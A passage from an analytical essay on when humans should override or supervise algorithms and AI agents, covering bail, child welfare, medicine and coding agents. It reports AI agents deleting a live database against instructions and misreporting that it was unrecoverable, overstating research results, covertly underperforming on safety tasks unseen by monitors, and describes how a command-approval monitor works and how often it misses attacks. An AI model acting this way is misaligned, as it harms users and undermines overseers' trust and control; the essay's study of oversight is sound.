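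M(judge) comes straight from the records, but M(algorithm) has to be estimated, because judges had detained some of the low-scoring defendants. The researchers could estimate it because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 90% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 15%. Extending the line to a judge who releases all of them gives 16%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. If a judge whose release rate matches the algorithm's has a misconduct rate of 18%, her ΔM is 2 points.

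On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than choosing at random whom to release.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

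Letting only the good judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, and the only notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The result depends heavily on extending the line. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the detained defendants would have behaved perfectly or as badly as possible if released. Angelova and colleagues tried several other ways of drawing the line and got similar answers, which is reassuring.

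These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. Most of what they knew was on the same few pages as the score. The findings are therefore strong evidence against letting people in that position override an algorithm, but weaker evidence about judges who have time to question a defendant.

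### A fault in a child-protection score

A technical fault in a child-welfare scoring system provides evidence for the resilience view. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a score from 1 to 20 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases. The county later discovered that the system had been reading some family records as zeros, which made some scores wrong.

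In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been, so they could compare cases in which workers saw the same score but only some of the scores were right. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers were right to be more concerned about the underestimated group.

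Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system had mistakenly flagged as needing approval to skip, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Below the top scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions.

Workers could have produced much of this pattern by ignoring the score and reading the family's records, which were still correct. They didn't ignore it entirely, because cases in the highest-risk group had a 58% chance of an investigation before the county introduced the score and 71% afterwards. But these workers had learned the job without a score, and they could use both the records and the phone call. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, which can't be determined from these data.

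The "right" score in this study is also only the algorithm's own estimate with the correct inputs. The study shows that people can catch a faulty calculation, but it is weaker evidence on whether they can tell when a properly calculated prediction will be wrong, which the bail judges mostly failed to do.

### Randomised trials in child protection

A randomised trial can avoid much of this guesswork. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran one in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see a risk score for only a random half of households. The researchers then checked state hospital records for signs of harm, starting 30 days after the report.

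An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068). The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose better in other ways. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

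The score summarised a family's history and did not take account of the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved the teams from searching old records and left them more time to think about what had changed. Teams with the score wrote more in their notes about timing and about who had custody, which fits this explanation. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases.

This part of the trial compares people who have an algorithm with people who don't. It is good evidence for adding the algorithm, but it can't show what the people contributed. Measuring that would have required a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which the law did not allow. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation.

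| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Workers did not investigate | Try a range of benefits from a visit | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, but workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone for any realistic benefit from a visit. The difference was not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is too strong.

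The hypothetical automated system used for comparison was also weak. It would have left out a child with no history but a clear report of sexual abuse, a case that state law requires the county to investigate. Anyone automating the decision would add a rule for such cases, and a current language model could read the allegation.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records and followed 4,752 referrals. These supervisors did respond to high scores, arranging more services and foster-care placements for the children at greatest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So people can benefit from a score both by following it and by using it to direct their attention elsewhere. But this trial also does not show how the score would have done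 alone.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment on taking case assignment away from managers in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts randomly received a list of cases drawn up by either their manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm, probably because the managers had information about their staff and the cases that the algorithm lacked. Simply suggesting a completion date raised the share by about 4 points, an effect about as large as the managers' advantage. The on-time share doesn't measure how well the analysts handled the cases.

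### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on non-generative AI. They compared each human–AI team with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. On average the teams did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams tended to do better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

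Arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions in 100, and the person will be right on only 8 of those. Someone who overrides the machine at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. Overriding raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the overrides. For example, overriding on 6 questions and being right on 4 of them would raise accuracy to 92%.

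Overriding a machine correctly gets harder as machines improve. If the machine is right 98% of the time, the same person is right in only about 8% of disagreements. A reviewer whose overrides improved the results a few years ago could now be making them worse, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before.

In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), using AI agents to search for papers, read them and do the calculations. The update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, human-AI teams did better than humans alone, here by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, by 0.35.

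Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. The benchmark is also demanding because researchers pick the better of the human and the AI after seeing the scores, so a lucky result for either makes the team look worse. Experiments also had to be published in peer-reviewed journals or proceedings, so many presumably tested models that have since been replaced. A stronger AI would probably increase the team's shortfall unless people learned to override it less.

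Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control how the experiments divided the work. But it makes sense, because a person who does a separate part adds something even if the AI would do better on every question they both answered.

### Diagnosis and mammography

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI system with generalist doctors, working separately through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

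The typical cases matter more because a medical journal tends to pick unusual ones. A 33-point gap on the typical cases is very large. The main criticism, reported by 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, is that hospitals would give the hardest cases to specialists or a team, not to a generalist. 박 also reports that Microsoft has started a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

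In this test the AI worked alone, so the results don't show what a doctor with the power to override it would have added. By the arithmetic above, a generalist who is right half as often as the AI would have to choose overrides very carefully. Doctors also do things that the simulation doesn't include, such as noticing that a patient has left something out of the story.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists still read the mammograms when AI was used. About 106,000 women had their mammograms checked either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI. The AI rated each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most of the lower-risk images then went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists with AI detected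 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms.

With AI, the share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter. But screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, which would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings is a better sign of benefit. Those cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI.

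This trial supports removing one of the two people from most readings, but not both, because no group of women was assessed by the AI alone. Microsoft's result doesn't fill that gap, since it concerns a different task and system. A trial with three groups (doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors who can override the AI) would show directly whether the override was worth keeping.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

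People who are good at correcting a machine may get worse at it after relying on it for a while. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983, and a 2025 study of Polish doctors appeared to find it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) looked at four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

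The researchers counted how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

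The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Outside researchers objected that doctors with so much more work might find fewer adenomas because they were hurried or tired. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

The objection is stronger because, even when the doctors used the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without any help a few months earlier. AI of this kind usually raises detection, so either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or the working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems more likely for at least part of the fall.

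The doctors were also still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was regular practice at manual control, and they were getting plenty of it. If they did lose skill, part-time practice was not enough to prevent it, and hospitals that use AI for every patient should expect a larger loss.

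## Removing people from work done by AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can edit files, run commands and start experiments while a person supervises. That person is an operator, as a pilot is, and has four roles that a company could remove separately: approving each step before the agent takes it, reviewing the finished work, stepping in when something fails, and learning from failures in order to change the system. The case for removing people from approval is much stronger than the case for removing them from the other three roles.

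### Approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of its requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

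Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people notice harmful commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's software for checking commands blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
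| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers can be calculated from its totals. Few other studies of operators measure r_h and r_m, the shares of disturbances that the person and the machine deal with, on the same disturbances. Testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed, so using testers and software together would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

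The testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer responsible for a company's live database might be more careful. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's account of people watching uneventful displays would predict such a fall, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because business customers who use the software produce about 25% more code changes.

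Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software, called auto mode, hands approval to a second AI model. The agent can read files, and edit those in its own project, without approval. Before the agent does anything riskier, the second model checks the user's request and the command the agent is trying to run. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve a bad command. A quick filter flags suspicious commands, and the model then reasons about those at greater length. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

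In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepted that a user who carefully checks every command might do better than the software, but the later experiment suggests that few users do.

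Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The auto mode percentage would also be lower, without any gain in safety, if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode.

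Simon Willison, who writes about software, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the same models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks, so the test shows little about what auto mode added.

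People are better at judging plans than individual commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. They may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it. A plan also covers many steps in one decision. These are reasons to ask people about the plan and let software check the commands.

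### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.)

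Anthropic plausibly sees this as a shift from approving everything to stepping in when it matters. But someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data may also have survivorship bias, since users who had a bad experience could have given up long before their 750th session.

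The agent does some of the oversight itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, much as a Waymo asks a remote human agent for help. Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Reviewing the finished work

AI now writes three-quarters of Google's new code, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that people remain involved as parts of AI research become automated.

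The 88% measures how often people take part, not how much they improve the result. A developer who caught a disastrous mistake and one who suggested a neater approach would presumably both count.

There is better evidence that reviewers still have something to correct. Cognition, which makes coding agents, published *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept AI-written changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a best score of 49.1%. A maintainer may reject a change because it is clumsy or hard to maintain, so the score doesn't mean that half the changes would have caused failures.

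Research results need even more checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' reports also overstated their results and would have misled a reviewer who read only the reports. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff noticed this, but automated monitors mostly missed it.

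Another program can do some of the reviewing, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one automated reviewer of research papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own.

How much review an agent needs also depends on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A company could reasonably drop human review for one kind of task and keep it for another.

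The amount of code that AI agents produce makes careful review difficult. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person at Anthropic has risen eightfold. If people spent as much time on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a similar shift towards debugging and understanding code, though a company that sells debugging technology commissioned the survey.

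None of these figures shows how many failures human review prevents. A company could measure this by letting a random half of its low-risk changes skip human review, then counting the failures in each half.

### Tests and proofs in place of a reviewer

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a striking case for less human review. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig. Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The engineer would have had to read about 1.7 lines a second to cover nearly 49,000 lines in each eight-hour day, so one person could not have reviewed the code line by line.

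A translation is well suited to this because the original program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs, look for differences, and keep the old version until they trust the new one. A new product has no original to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct.

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that developers are relying less on reading code and more on evidence the agent can produce, such as screenshots and passing tests. Tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. If the agent writes both the program and its tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

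A mathematical proof can cover every case within its scope. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. A simple, well-tested program can check each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude or read its reasoning. Experts used to need years to write proofs like these. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

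This is very good evidence that machines can take over one part of a reviewer's job. But a proof establishes only the property somebody wrote down. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the programs give the right answer, or what happens with larger inputs. People still have to check that the property is the one they need, although the property is usually much shorter than the code.

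### Stepping in after a failure

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

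Lemkin's intervention is good evidence for keeping someone who can doubt what the agent reports. He was also the only person who could have known he still needed the data. But his scepticism helped only because there was a backup from which to recover it.

Blame was harder to assign for an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported the following February that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This interrupted a service that customers use to track their costs, in one region of China, for 13 hours. Amazon called it user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

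Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame the engineer, who may have served as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amazon was probably right about the permissions, since tighter ones would have blocked the deletion even if the agent had attempted it. But that doesn't explain why the agent tried to delete a working environment. An investigator who stopped at "user error" would miss a fault that Amazon could fix for every customer.

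Researchers have also measured how often people have to step in, though mostly with older kinds of automation. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) did a keyword search of more than 10,000 reports in The VOID, a public database of software incidents. She found 459 reports that mentioned automation and narrowed these to 189. People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents involving automation.

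The 75% figure shows that automated systems often need rescuing in incidents serious enough for someone to write a public report. It doesn't show how often they need rescuing overall, because companies rarely publish a report when software restarts a failed server and nobody notices. Public reports therefore leave out many of software's successful recoveries, just as pilots' routine recoveries go unrecorded. The figure also doesn't show whether a current agent could have carried out the repairs.

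### Learning from failures

After Lemkin lost his database, a rule separating test data from live data could protect other customers even if their agents made the same mistake. Anthropic logs its own agents' misbehaviour for a similar reason. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of a project's code). The agent deleted copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Anthropic now uses such cases to decide what auto mode should block.

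People and software can share this work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. Anthropic changed the software, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had caught before, which matters because a correction can introduce new failures. Apollo's attacks were artificial, so they don't show how often auto mode would fail in ordinary use.

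An agent could probably search the logs for patterns, propose a new rule and run the tests, but it is less clear that an agent should decide which failures are acceptable. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to release a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI has not compared this practice with leaving those decisions to an agent.

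In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly from tests of what AI can do, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping up as the research accelerates. They propose metrics to track this. Companies would need these measurements before removing people from oversight, because the harm could take a long time to appear. Engineers who no longer read code or repair failures may gradually lose the knowledge they need to improve the system, as the Polish doctors may have lost some skill at finding growths.

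### How easily people can detect and undo an error

The case for removing people is strongest where errors show up quickly and someone can reverse them.

| Task | How an error comes to light | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an existing program | The old and new versions behave differently | Yes, if they kept the old version |
| Editing a project's code | Tests fail, or users report a fault | Usually, by restoring an earlier version |
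| Changing a live database | Sometimes at once, sometimes only when the data are needed | Only with a good backup |
| Publishing private data | Possibly never | No |
| Reporting a research result | Someone inspects or repeats the experiment | Partly, since others may already have relied on it |

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, an AI model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. That share is reassuringly small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Some of these were probably trivial, since an email to a customer counts as irreversible. The figures are approximate because the model had limited information about each action.

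Being able to undo errors also depends on how people organise the work. Google's 2025 survey of software teams found that adopting AI raised both the amount of software they delivered and its instability. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, summarises the survey's advice as working in small batches and being able to return reliably to an earlier version. A team that works this way can review less because its errors are easier to undo. If an agent changes thousands of lines at once, the team may not know which change to reverse.

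Separate permissions help even when nobody notices an error in time. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, just as hospital staff can't misconnect tubes that don't fit together. This protects the system whether the agent misunderstood, an attacker misled it or the user asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its own experiment is a reason not to rely on that review alone.

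### Where the comparison with pilots fails

A pilot usually watches one aircraft, while a developer may have several agents working at once and get hundreds of approval requests a day. The agents can also finish many steps while the developer reads about one step. Adding reviewers would help with the volume, but they would still see mostly harmless commands and might start approving them without looking.

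Pilots train on the type of aircraft they fly and know what a safe approach looks like, but a reviewer may have less expertise than the agent in the programming language or problem involved. Like doctors who disagree with a more accurate AI, such a reviewer will often be wrong to override the agent. The reviewer may still have information the agent lacks, such as which customers depend on an old feature or whether a database is really a test copy. Companies would get more from reviewers by asking them about those things than by asking whether a command looks safe.

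Software also has the advantage over aircraft that people can usually stop it. An agent can often wait overnight for an answer, so people can still make the few decisions that can't be undone, even though they would be far too slow to approve every command.

Researchers can also copy a program and its data, then give the same task to an agent working alone and to one with a human supervisor. A software company could rerun last month's failures both ways, whereas nobody could repeat the flight of United 232 without its crew.
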